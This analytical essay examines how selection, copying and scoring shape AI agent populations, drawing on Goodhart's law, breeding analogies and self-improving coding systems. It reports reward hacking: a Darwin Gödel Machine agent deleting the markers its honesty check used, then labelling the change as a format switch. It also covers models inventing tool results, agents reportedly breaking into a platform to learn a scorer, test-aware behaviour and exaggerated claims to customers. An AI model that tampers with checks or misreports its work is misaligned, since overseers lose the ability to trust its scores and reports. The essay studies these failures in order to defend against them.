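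Selection in the token market was severe. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The two conditions replaced agents at about the same rate, so turnover alone cannot explain the difference. This dominance by one lineage creates a second way for traits to change together. When one founder's descendants take over, any habit in its prompt that survives rewriting spreads with them, even if the habit has no effect on token use. Such associations depend on which founder's descendants take over, so they should differ from run to run. The loss of accuracy was more consistent, since every run of the token market ended with lower accuracy than every run of the accuracy market.

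Pilgrim and colleagues set out to show that such evolution can happen and chose conditions that made it easy to see. They used one model and one kind of problem. In a pilot, the agents solved about half of the five-digit problems, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. The researchers also used the pilot to adjust the rewriting instructions, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents never traded or communicated. The two markets differ in both the fine and the charge for tokens, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

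The most important limit is that the token market does not penalize wrong answers. A customer who checked the sums would soon stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this but point out that in some lines of work nobody can or does check the answers, and that most deployed systems charge for tokens or limit them. As a follow-up, they suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. Biologists have an equation for selection on two traits at once.

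### The equation for several traits

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, distinguish between selection within one generation, which anyone can measure without knowing how inheritance works, and the response in the next generation, which depends on heritable variation. For two traits, the response is

change in trait 1 = V1 × β1 + C × β2

change in trait 2 = V2 × β2 + C × β1

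V1 and V2 are the heritable variances, which measure how much individuals differ in ways they pass on. C is the heritable covariance, which is positive if parents with a high value of one trait tend to have offspring with a high value of the other. Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness per unit of that trait when the other trait stays the same. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equation in this form.

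Suppose token use and accuracy each have a heritable variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A firm charges for tokens, which puts a selection gradient of −0.5 on token use and none on accuracy. Token use then falls by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 per generation, and accuracy falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

To hold accuracy steady, the firm has to reward it just enough to cancel this loss. That takes a gradient of 0.4 on accuracy, since 1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0. But rewarding accuracy also increases token use, so the net change in token use is −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.18. Each generation, the firm therefore gets only 36 per cent of the 0.5 reduction it would have had without the reward for accuracy.

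When both variances are 1 and the covariance is C, the share of the saving that remains is 1 − C². That share is 75 per cent at a covariance of 0.5 and about 10 per cent at 0.95. At a covariance of 1, none of the saving remains, and no payment rule can make these agents terser without making them less accurate.

The correlation of 0.82 in the arithmetic market is between observed traits, so it is not the heritable covariance, even though it is close to the 0.8 in this example. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, writes the covariance among observed traits as the sum of a heritable part and an environmental part. An agent that happens to write out its working in one round, because of randomness in the model's output, will probably use more tokens and be right more often in that round. This raises the observed correlation, but the agent's copies inherit nothing from it.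 One could estimate the heritable covariance by comparing the accuracy of copies of wordy parents with that of copies of terse ones. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their prompts and transcripts, so somebody could do this.

Holsinger also warns that long-range calculations assume constant heritable variances and covariances. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents, because their owners can quickly change how they work. If every agent received a calculator, the terse ones could be accurate too, and most of the covariance would presumably disappear. That would be better than rewarding accuracy and losing the token saving.

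The equation also explains why a trait's spread is poor evidence that selection favours the trait itself. LibreTexts describes a population of Darwin's finches in which only 15 per cent of 634 birds survived from 1976 to 1977. Survivors had longer bills than average, and the average bill was 3 per cent longer in the next generation. Yet the selection gradient on bill length was slightly negative (−0.144). Bills became longer because heavier birds and birds with deeper bills survived better, and both traits had genetic correlations of at least 0.9 with bill length. Similarly, a firm whose agents are becoming more polite may be rewarding a different trait that is correlated with politeness.

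### Forty years of selection for milk

Dairy breeding is an unusually well-documented case because one herd served as a control for four decades. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79 per cent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days.

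From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins without selection and continually selected another for milk, both under the same conditions. The unselected line's yield and fertility did not change, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. This suggests that selection, rather than changes in feeding or housing, caused the trends. Nobody was breeding for low fertility, and no genetic evaluation of daughters' pregnancy rates existed until 2003. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, breeders wrongly expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility.

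Before 1985, official evaluations of the cattle covered only a few traits, and more were added later. In the first twenty years, 35 per cent of the genetic markers that Ma and colleagues examined changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 10 per cent in the second twenty years. Ma and colleagues consider this slowdown consistent with breeders selecting for more traits at once. They also found that *DGAT1*, the gene with the best-established effect on milk production, had hardly changed in frequency since the mid-1980s. Selecting for more fat through this gene lowers milk and protein yields, and vice versa, so selection for fat apparently offset selection for milk and protein.

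Breeders can correct the problem by adding the neglected trait to the measure. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their selection index, a weighted sum of traits, since 1994. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein* reports that the genetic trend for fertility among Nordic Holstein bulls has risen, even though heredity typically accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in fertility traits. The firm in the worked example would use the same kind of index, with weights of 0.4 on accuracy and −0.5 on tokens.

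### Rewarding conduct as well as performance

Good conduct could also go into the index. But conduct and performance often conflict in a single decision, and the right choice depends on the case. For example, an assistant may receive an urgent request for a slightly confidential document, or a trivial request for one that nobody outside the firm should see. Brennan and colleagues call how an agent settles such conflicts "adjudication", and express it as the share of the agent's copies that complete the task in each kind of situation.

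Their model adds different situations to the selection process described earlier, in which only copies that take the rewarded action leave descendants. In some situations, people sometimes reward sending the document and sometimes reward withholding it. In others, they never reward sending it. The fastest-growing lineage sends the document in each situation as often as people reward sending it there, so it never sends it where they never reward it. Brennan and colleagues then ask how close three kinds of policy come to this ideal. Their example has 144 equally likely situations, with task stakes (such as urgency) and conduct stakes (such as sensitivity) that each range from 0.25 to 3. People never reward sending the document when the conduct stakes are 2 or more.

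A task-only policy completes the task every time, so it beats every other policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Among people, its lineage lasts only until a round rewards conduct, which takes 1.6 rounds on average in this example.

A fixed linear policy gives each objective a constant weight. With the best possible weights for the example, the probability of completing the task is

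1 / (1 + exp(−(2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes)))

The agent should never send a document with conduct stakes of 2.5. If the task stakes are 1, it sends such a document 0.5 per cent of the time. At 3, the top of the range, it does so 29 per cent of the time, and at 6, which is more urgent than any situation in the example, more than 99 per cent. A valuable enough task can therefore lead the agent to break the rule. The designer could set the weight on task stakes to zero, but then the agent would complete the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done. With the best weights, the lineage grows about 7 per cent a round more slowly than the ideal one.

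The learned policy applies the earlier counting formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), to each situation separately, where k is the number of times people rewarded the task in n encounters. After 139 encounters in which nobody rewarded sending the document, the agent sends it 0.7 per cent of the time, no matter how urgent the request is. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning socialization when people supply the rewards. In a situation the agent has never met, it completes the task half the time, and the learned policy overtakes the fixed weights only after about 1,260 rounds, or nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 rounds, the lineage grows only about 0.5 per cent a round more slowly than the ideal.

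### How easily later training undoes good conduct

A policy that learns from rewards also learns from rewards for bad behaviour. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times among people who never rewarded a prohibited task, and then moves to a sandbox that always rewards it. The agent needs 100 encounters there before it completes the task at least half the time, but the first violation is likely to come much sooner. Checking one copy's action at each encounter will more likely than not find a violation within 12 encounters. With 100 copies running at once, checking them all has about a 63 per cent chance of finding a violation at the first encounter.

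Forgetting earlier training makes the agent easier to corrupt. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was rewarded most recently. Seven encounters in the sandbox are enough to reverse its disposition, however long people trained it beforehand.

One alternative is to prohibit the action outright, which no later training can undo. Brennan and colleagues compare a prohibition with a learner that starts out open-minded and one that starts as if it had already seen people reward withholding the document 10,000 times. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation.

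| Starting point | Expected violations if people never reward the task | Chance that a 100-copy deployment survives if people reward the task 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded learner | 4.5 | 92% |
| Learner with a strong presumption | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The second column counts violations in one checked decision per encounter. In the third, a deployment fails if none of its copies takes the rewarded action. The strong presumption prevents nearly all violations when the designer is right, but when the designer is wrong, almost as many deployments fail as under a prohibition. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions where the designer can be certain of the rule, and learning where people's judgements are uncertain or may change. If a single violation would end the whole deployment and the designer is unsure of the rule, no policy they consider guarantees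 that the deployment survives.

In the 144-situation example, a small neural network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept retraining on its whole history, came within about 0.1 per cent a round of ideal growth. After 21 sandbox encounters with each situation, it broke the rule 12 per cent of the time in situations where people had never rewarded the task. The same kind of network without access to its history did so more than 97 per cent of the time after only 3.5 encounters.

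Networks that learned instead to repeat their own rewarded actions settled on whichever action people rewarded more often, and they grew far more slowly than the ideal. When they had their full history, they still obeyed the rule in the sandbox wherever people had never rewarded breaking it, so a network in this model can grow slowly without behaving badly.

The case for matching people's rewards assumes shared risk, all-or-nothing copying, and a lineage so large that chance never wipes out a minority of its copies. An agent's learned policy settles on people's trade-offs only if the agent can tell situations apart, correctly observes which action people rewarded, and meets each situation repeatedly while their judgements stay the same. Agents in the model cannot ask for clarification or manipulate the people who judge them. Even if all these conditions hold, agents learn what their surroundings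 reward, which may not be what people ought to want.

Conduct is also easier to adjust in the model than accuracy was in the arithmetic market. The learned policy keeps a separate count for each situation, so training it in one does not change its behaviour in the others. But a language model uses the same weights in every situation. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many unrelated ways. If conduct in different situations is correlated like this, a sandbox that rewards breaking one rule could also make a language model more likely to break rules that never came up there.

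## Selecting for the score instead of the purpose

A sandbox scorer that checks only whether an agent finished its task measures less than the agent's owner cares about. Most measures have this gap. Suppose the invoice firm copies the agents that report the most errors. An agent can raise its count by finding overcharges, or by reporting every missing comma in an address. If the firm makes more copies of agents whose prompts encourage comma reports, those prompts spread, and the average count rises while the firm pays as many wrong invoices as before. This is proxy capture, the spread of agents that score well on the measure (the quantity the firm uses to decide which agents to copy or fund) without serving the purpose (what the people who set the measure wanted).

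An agent that discovers the comma trick is exploiting its reward, usually called reward hacking. This becomes proxy capture only if the firm then copies that agent or gives it more work. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This wasn't proxy capture, because nobody was copying the agents that succeeded. Proxy capture can also happen without any agent discovering the trick. A rewriting model may add the comma instruction by accident, and copying can then spread it.

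The loss of accuracy in the token-charging market was a different problem, because accuracy fell there only through its correlation with length. Removing the trait distinguishes the two cases. An agent without the comma instruction scores lower, whereas a terse agent that became accurate at the same length would have lost nothing in the token market.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these mechanisms.

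In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer's rank is partly due to factors other than the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The invoice agent that flags the most errors may be careful, but it may also have a low threshold for calling something an error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes agents outside the range in which the correlation held. Among the firm's first twenty agents, those that send suppliers more questions might catch more overcharges. After thirty rounds of copying the agents that ask the most, the agents might send forty questions per invoice, and suppliers would stop answering. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the original data don't show where the correlation stops holding.

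In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. In the arithmetic market, by contrast, selecting for length would probably have raised accuracy.

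In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure itself, as when an invoice agent edits the log the firm uses to count errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered this unlikely in its own experiments because its models were not capable enough, but warned that later systems might be capable of it. Within three years, a self-modifying coding agent had tampered with the log used to score it.

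### How much quality a high score buys

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Let an agent's score be the sum of its quality and its gaming, where gaming means anything that raises the score without serving the purpose. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed across agents, and measure both from their averages. For an agent with a given score,

expected quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(gaming))

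where V is the variance. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. If quality and gaming each have a variance of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 agents scores about 3.5 above average. Half of this, about 1.8, is quality.

If the variance of gaming is nine times that of quality, the standard deviation of scores is √10, and the best agent scores about 7.9. A tenth of that, about 0.8, is quality. The winner scores more than twice as high as before but is less than half as good. A firm that could observe quality directly would have found an agent with a quality of 2.5.

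*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. Here, the firm would multiply every score by the fraction in the formula. This gives it a realistic forecast of how good its chosen agent will be, but it still chooses the same agent, because all the scores shrink by the same proportion.

So far, selecting by score has still raised quality somewhat. It lowers quality when gaming takes enough away from quality, for instance because both use the same limited computing budget. In this model, that happens whenever the covariance between quality and gaming is below −V(quality). Suppose quality has a variance of 1, gaming again has nine times that variance, and the two have a correlation of −0.5. The covariance is then −1.5, below the limit of −1, and the highest-scoring of 100 agents scores 6.6 above average while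 its quality is about 0.5 below average.

Rare exploits that raise scores by a large amount can also make harder selection worse than mild selection. Suppose one agent in 100 has an exploit that adds 10 points to its score, unrelated to its quality, and the others do not game the score. On average, the best scorer has a quality of 1.4 among ten agents, 1.1 among 100, and 0.8 among 200. A larger group is more likely to include an agent with the exploit, and that agent wins even if it is mediocre.

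El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long. A correlation between score and quality among ordinary agents is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the highest scorers.

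### What repeated copying adds

A single choice leaves the firm with one overrated agent. If the firm copies that agent, the copies' scores depend on whether they inherit what inflated the original's score. Suppose the agent scored 3.5 and half of that was unearned. If the unearned half was luck on one test, the copies inherit only the agent's quality and average about 1.8 on the next test, so the firm can see that it overestimated the original. If the unearned half came from a line in the prompt that games the test, the copies inherit that line and score about 3.5 again, which makes the inflated score look reliable.

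Gaming also accumulates over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose the firm makes 100 variants of its current agent each round and keeps the best scorer. Each variant's quality and gaming differ from its parent's by independent random amounts with a variance of 1. After ten rounds, the score has risen by about 35, of which about 18 is quality. If the changes in gaming have a variance of 9 instead, the score rises by about 79, more than twice as much, but quality rises by only about 8, less than half as much.

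These calculations assume that both kinds of improvement remain equally available, which is unlikely. Quality may approach the limit of the underlying model while agents continue to find new ways to game the score. If the standard deviation of changes in quality falls from 1 to 1/3 while that of changes in gaming stays at 1, the gain in quality falls from 1.8 to 0.3 a round and the gain in gaming rises from 1.8 to 2.4. The total score still rises by 2.6 a round, so the firm might notice a modest slowdown but not that nine tenths of the increase now comes from gaming.

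### Cases from before language models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) presents anecdotes that Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues gathered from other researchers. In one, Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying computer programs from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates still began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

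Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and then copied themselves faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors. The programs were far too simple to understand that they were being tested, but deleting those that replicated faster in the test was enough to favour programs that passed it and replicated faster elsewhere.

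Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, wrote its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were difficult to build because the rules could change the program's code, including any safeguards. He eventually moved a small part of the system into code that the rules could not change.

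People can produce the same effect without anyone cheating. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a population of laboratories in which careful methods reduce false positives but slow output. Laboratories more often copy the methods of those that publish the most. Over time, effort declines and the proportion of false findings rises, even though no laboratory changes its methods strategically. The model shows that publication counts could have this effect on a field, but it doesn't measure how much they have.

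### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with selection on test results. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round, it picks parents from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model reads the logs of a parent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes by editing its own code. The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, stays the same.

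The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects its chance of becoming a parent later. If α is the fraction of tests an agent passes and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, the agent's weight in the draw is

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that has no children has a weight of 0.5 if it passes half the tests and 0.047 if it passes a fifth, so the weaker agent is about a tenth as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight has fallen to 0.045, and the weaker one is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The rule still favors high scores, but an agent's chance of selection falls as it produces more working children.

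The first agent solved 20 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software faults. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share solved rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
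| Always copies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that always branches from the highest scorer follows the score most strictly, yet it finished ten points below the full system on SWE-bench and eight points below it on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the lineage that led to the full system's best agent included two agents that scored below their parents, and a strict rule might have abandoned the lineage at either point. An archive also keeps variety available, which matters when a leading agent needs replacing. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the eight-point gap is large compared with the variation between runs. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated 22,000 dollars.

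Some of the agents' measured improvement may be specific to the tasks that guided selection. The Polyglot result of 38 per cent came from 50 tasks used during the search, and was a gain of 24 points over the first agent. On the full set, the same agent solved 30.7 per cent and the first agent 14.2, a gain of 16.5 points. Selection on a noisy score would produce a smaller gain on the full set, but 50 tasks are few enough that the difference could be chance.

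Other results suggest real skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent, although it was not selected on Polyglot. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent using the same model. The agent selected on Polyglot transferred less well. It solved 24.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent, and when the researchers replaced its model, o3-mini, with either of two Claude models, its advantage on Polyglot shrank to little more than one point. This looks more like an adaptation to o3-mini than evidence of generality, as Zhang and colleagues interpret it.

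The clearest failure came from a separate run with a different purpose. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call with invented test results instead of using the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever it actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent received up to one point for a log without such imitations, and up to one more for using tools in all its calls to the model.

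Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through honest measures, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

Anyone who picked the final agent by score would have taken the second one. It is less clear whether its trick would have spread. The usual rule for choosing parents excludes agents with perfect scores because they have nothing left to improve. If the rule treated 2.0 as perfect, this agent could have had no descendants, whereas an agent whose exploit earned 1.9 points would still have been eligible. Zhang and colleagues describe a single agent that satisfied the check without fixing the fault. Proxy capture could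 begin with such an agent, but their example doesn't show it spreading.

### Whether high scorers have good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tests will also be better at improving its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best average score among its descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, with each agent weighted by how often the system had tested it. For SICA, a similar system, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's current score is therefore a weak proxy when the purpose is to produce better agents later.

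Their alternative adds up the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A passes six tests out of ten, but its children pass only nine out of 30, for a total of 15 out of 40. Agent B passes four out of ten and its children pass 18 out of 30, for a total of 22 out of 40. Choosing by clade favours B, even though A's own score is higher. The system chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results still have a chance of being chosen.

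To test this measure fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the results most directly tied to the outcome it was meant to predict. Its weighted correlation with the descendants' best score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.41) and larger on Polyglot (0.87 against 0.36).

The final agents differed less than these correlations might suggest. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the clade rule reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger. The clade rule used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, although part of this saving comes from testing and creating agents in parallel.

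Clade totals reduce the effect of luck, because one agent's lucky result counts for little among those of its relatives. But they don't correct for gaming that descendants inherit. If an agent tampered with its log and passed the tampering on to 20 children, its clade total would be high.

Several systems built on these ideas in 2026. One of them, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changed how agents decide what to edit. In the earlier systems, each edit responds to one failure on one task. This system can also compare the same agent's attempts at different tasks, or two lineages' attempts at the same task, to find weaknesses that are not specific to a single test. Using an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it raised the Polyglot result from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same agent code running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 96.9 per cent. That shows the code did not depend on Qwen,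 but this result also comes from Polyglot, so it does not show whether the improvement carries over to other benchmarks.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, used separate tasks to guide the search and to measure its result. They ran each method twelve times for every combination of two models and two benchmarks. On the held-out tasks, the clade-based choice of parents did better than a rule based on the parent's own score in all four combinations, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. However, results within a method typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs. The methods are also not fully comparable because, although both used the same number of test evaluations, the parent-score rule used most of them on preliminary edits and then created only 24 new agents, against 144 or 176 for the clade-based one.

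Selecting by the parent's score for 24 rounds did no better overall than taking the best of the 96 preliminary edits. It was ahead in two settings and behind in two, never by much more than a point. Darzi and colleagues also tried predicting an edit's value from its text before running it. This gave the highest average in every setting, but on the HumanEval+ benchmark its lead over the clade-based choice could have been due to chance.

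### What hidden tests stop

An agent cannot tailor itself to a check it has never seen. In the experiment on invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from agents while the agents modified themselves, and found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. The perfect-scoring agent still got past a hidden check, because it could see the markers in its own code and remove them without knowing anything about the scorer.

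Keeping a test secret also protects it less against selection than against the agents themselves. Like the trading agent with a lucky streak, the winner of a secret test may have won by chance. If 100 agents each have a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, the best of them will solve about 68 per cent of a secret test of 50 tasks. If the firm breeds from the winner of each round for a year and reuses the same 50 tasks, heritable quirks that happen to suit those tasks will build up.

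A firm therefore needs a separate set of tasks that never influences which agents it copies, like the held-out sets that Darzi and colleagues used. The gap between the agents' results on the tasks used for selection and on the held-out tasks gives a rough estimate of how far they have adapted to the test itself. This protection gradually weakens if the firm keeps abandoning lineages that do badly on the held-out set, because those results then influence selection too.

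The measure also needs protection from the agents' edits, as Lenat found. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a language model rewrites the code around itself and can also rewrite the procedure that guides these changes, but it cannot change the scoring or the division of the data. On two sets of puzzles, the resulting agents solved 98 and 100 per cent of tasks they had not seen during the search. On the hardest game, which was too difficult for the underlying model, rewriting the code did not improve performance. Zhou also cites a 2026 evaluation that found that evolved agent code can severely overfit its tests and fail to beat simpler ways of using extra computing time.

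Hidden tests most favour agents that exploit what most tests have in common, such as a log format or a grader that prefers confident explanations. Agents that behave differently when they recognise a test also do well, and Ofria's programs show that selection can produce this behaviour without a clever agent. Making tests look like ordinary work reduces the advantage of recognising them, but it would not have stopped the programs that misbehaved only some of the time.

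### What changing the measure stops

A second test may reveal that an agent has adapted to the first. In the earlier example where gaming varies nine times as much as quality, suppose the firm averages nine measures, and gaming on each is independent of gaming on the others. Averaging cuts the variance of gaming from 9 to 1. The best of 100 agents then has a quality of 1.8 instead of 0.8, the same as if the firm had used a single good measure.

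Adding measures helps less if some tricks work on every measure, such as a fluent style that impresses any grader. If a third of the variance in gaming comes from such tricks, the best agent's quality is about 1.2 with nine measures and cannot exceed 1.25 with any number of them. As the firm adds measures, these general tricks make up more of the gaming that survives, so the firm breeds agents that use them.

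Rotating the measures, with a new one each round, stops specialised exploits from accumulating, because an exploit that helped in one round brings no advantage in the next. Each individual selection is still as poor as before. Rotation favours agents with general skill or general tricks, and perhaps agents that can work out which measure is in force. It also makes progress harder to track, since a fall in the average score may only mean that the new test is more difficult.

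Different measures can favor different agents even when nobody is gaming them. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared sixteen evolved "champions" with the agents they evolved from, running each on the same tasks eight times. It measured reliability, or how consistently an agent succeeds, and coverage, or how much it can do at all. Eight champions improved on both, and one became more reliable with the same coverage. Four improved on one and got worse on the other, and three got worse on both. A firm that alternated between these two measures would sometimes reverse its earlier choices. Each combination of method, agent type and benchmark contributed only one lineage, so the counts are weak evidence about which methods are better.

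### What random audits stop

In an audit, someone examines an agent's work thoroughly instead of relying on its score. This costs too much to do for every agent, so suppose the firm audits a random fraction p of its agents each round. An audit of an agent that games the score detects this with probability d, and the firm then removes the agent. If gaming otherwise gives agents 1 + g times as many copies as honest agents, it declines only when

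p × d > g / (1 + g)

With a 20 per cent advantage, p × d must exceed one sixth. If audits catch half of the gaming they examine, the firm has to audit at least a third of its agents every round. If gaming doubles an agent's copies, auditing every agent with the same detection rate is only just enough to stop gaming from spreading. Weakening the link between score and copies reduces g, so the firm needs fewer audits.

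The firm can also remove every agent that shares a prompt with an agent caught breaking the rules. A large lineage is likely to be detected early, just as checking 100 copies in the sandbox exposed violations much sooner than checking one. This works against a common exploit, but it favours lineages that stay small and those whose prompts have been rewritten so much that the firm no longer recognises them as relatives.

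Audits also select for gaming that auditors miss. Suppose the firm audits a quarter of its agents per round, and gaming gives an agent a 20 per cent advantage. Audits detect an obvious kind of gaming 80 per cent of the time and a subtle kind 10 per cent of the time. The number of obvious gamers then falls by 4 per cent a round relative to honest agents, while the number of subtle gamers grows by 17 per cent. If the population starts with one subtle gamer for every 1,000 honest agents, the two groups will be equal in number after about 44 rounds. For much of that time, the audits will seem to be working, because the kind of gaming they usually find is disappearing.

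Smaldino and McElreath extended their model so that laboratories repeated one another's studies and lost standing when their own findings failed to replicate. This slowed the decline in the quality of methods but did not stop it.

Auditing how an agent came about, as well as what it does, can make some of the subtle cases easier to find. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents, reports whether cheating was detected in each run alongside the run's score, so a high score need not count as a success. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a record of every modification in its archive. The agent with the perfect score was only two edits away from the first one, so an auditor would have had little to read. But a comment in the code described the removal of the markers as a switch to a "structured format", and an auditor who did not know what the markers were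 for could easily have approved it.

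## Selection by customers and audiences

A customer who hires an agent usually reads its promises before seeing any of its work. Suppose one bookkeeping agent catches 90 per cent of errors and says so, while another catches 80 per cent and claims 95. A customer who can compare only the claims hires the second. Customer choice therefore rewards persuasive claims as well as good work, and claims are much easier to improve. This is another example of Goodhart's law, but customers who later discover that an agent exaggerated can take their business elsewhere.

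### How often buyers must catch exaggeration

Suppose honest and exaggerating agents do equally good work, but customers are one and a half times as likely to choose an exaggerating agent. If customers never learn the truth and a firm copies agents in proportion to the customers they win, exaggerators grow from half of the population to 60 per cent in one round and 88 per cent in five.

Now suppose that a satisfied customer gives an agent N contracts on average, with the same chance of returning after each one, and that a customer who discovers an exaggeration never returns. Let a be the exaggerator's advantage in winning new customers (here 1.5), and d the chance that a customer discovers the exaggeration during any one contract. Honesty pays better when

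d > (a − 1) / (N − 1)

If N is 5, the honest agent's 40 customers bring it 200 contracts. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the exaggerator's 60 customers stay for an average of 4.2 contracts each and bring it 250 in total. If the chance is 20 per cent, they stay for an average of 2.8 contracts each and bring it 167.

| Average contracts from a satisfied customer | Chance of discovery per contract above which honesty pays |
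|---|---|
| 1.5 or fewer | None is high enough |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 2.6% |

These thresholds rise if customers sometimes wrongly conclude that an honest agent has exaggerated. If they make this mistake in 5 per cent of contracts, the threshold for N = 5 rises from 12.5 to 20 per cent.

Customers who buy only once cannot punish an agent by not returning, so the penalty has to come from refunds, fines or warnings to other customers. If each discovered exaggeration costs the agent the profit from R contracts, honesty is more profitable when d > (1 − 1/a) / R. If the agent loses only its profit on the contract itself, R is 1 and customers must catch a third of exaggerations. If it loses the profit from five contracts, catching 6.7 per cent is enough.

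### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how learning from an audience's choices affects language models' honesty. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. A model wrote two messages from each source, and GPT-4o mini, playing each of 20 different people, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

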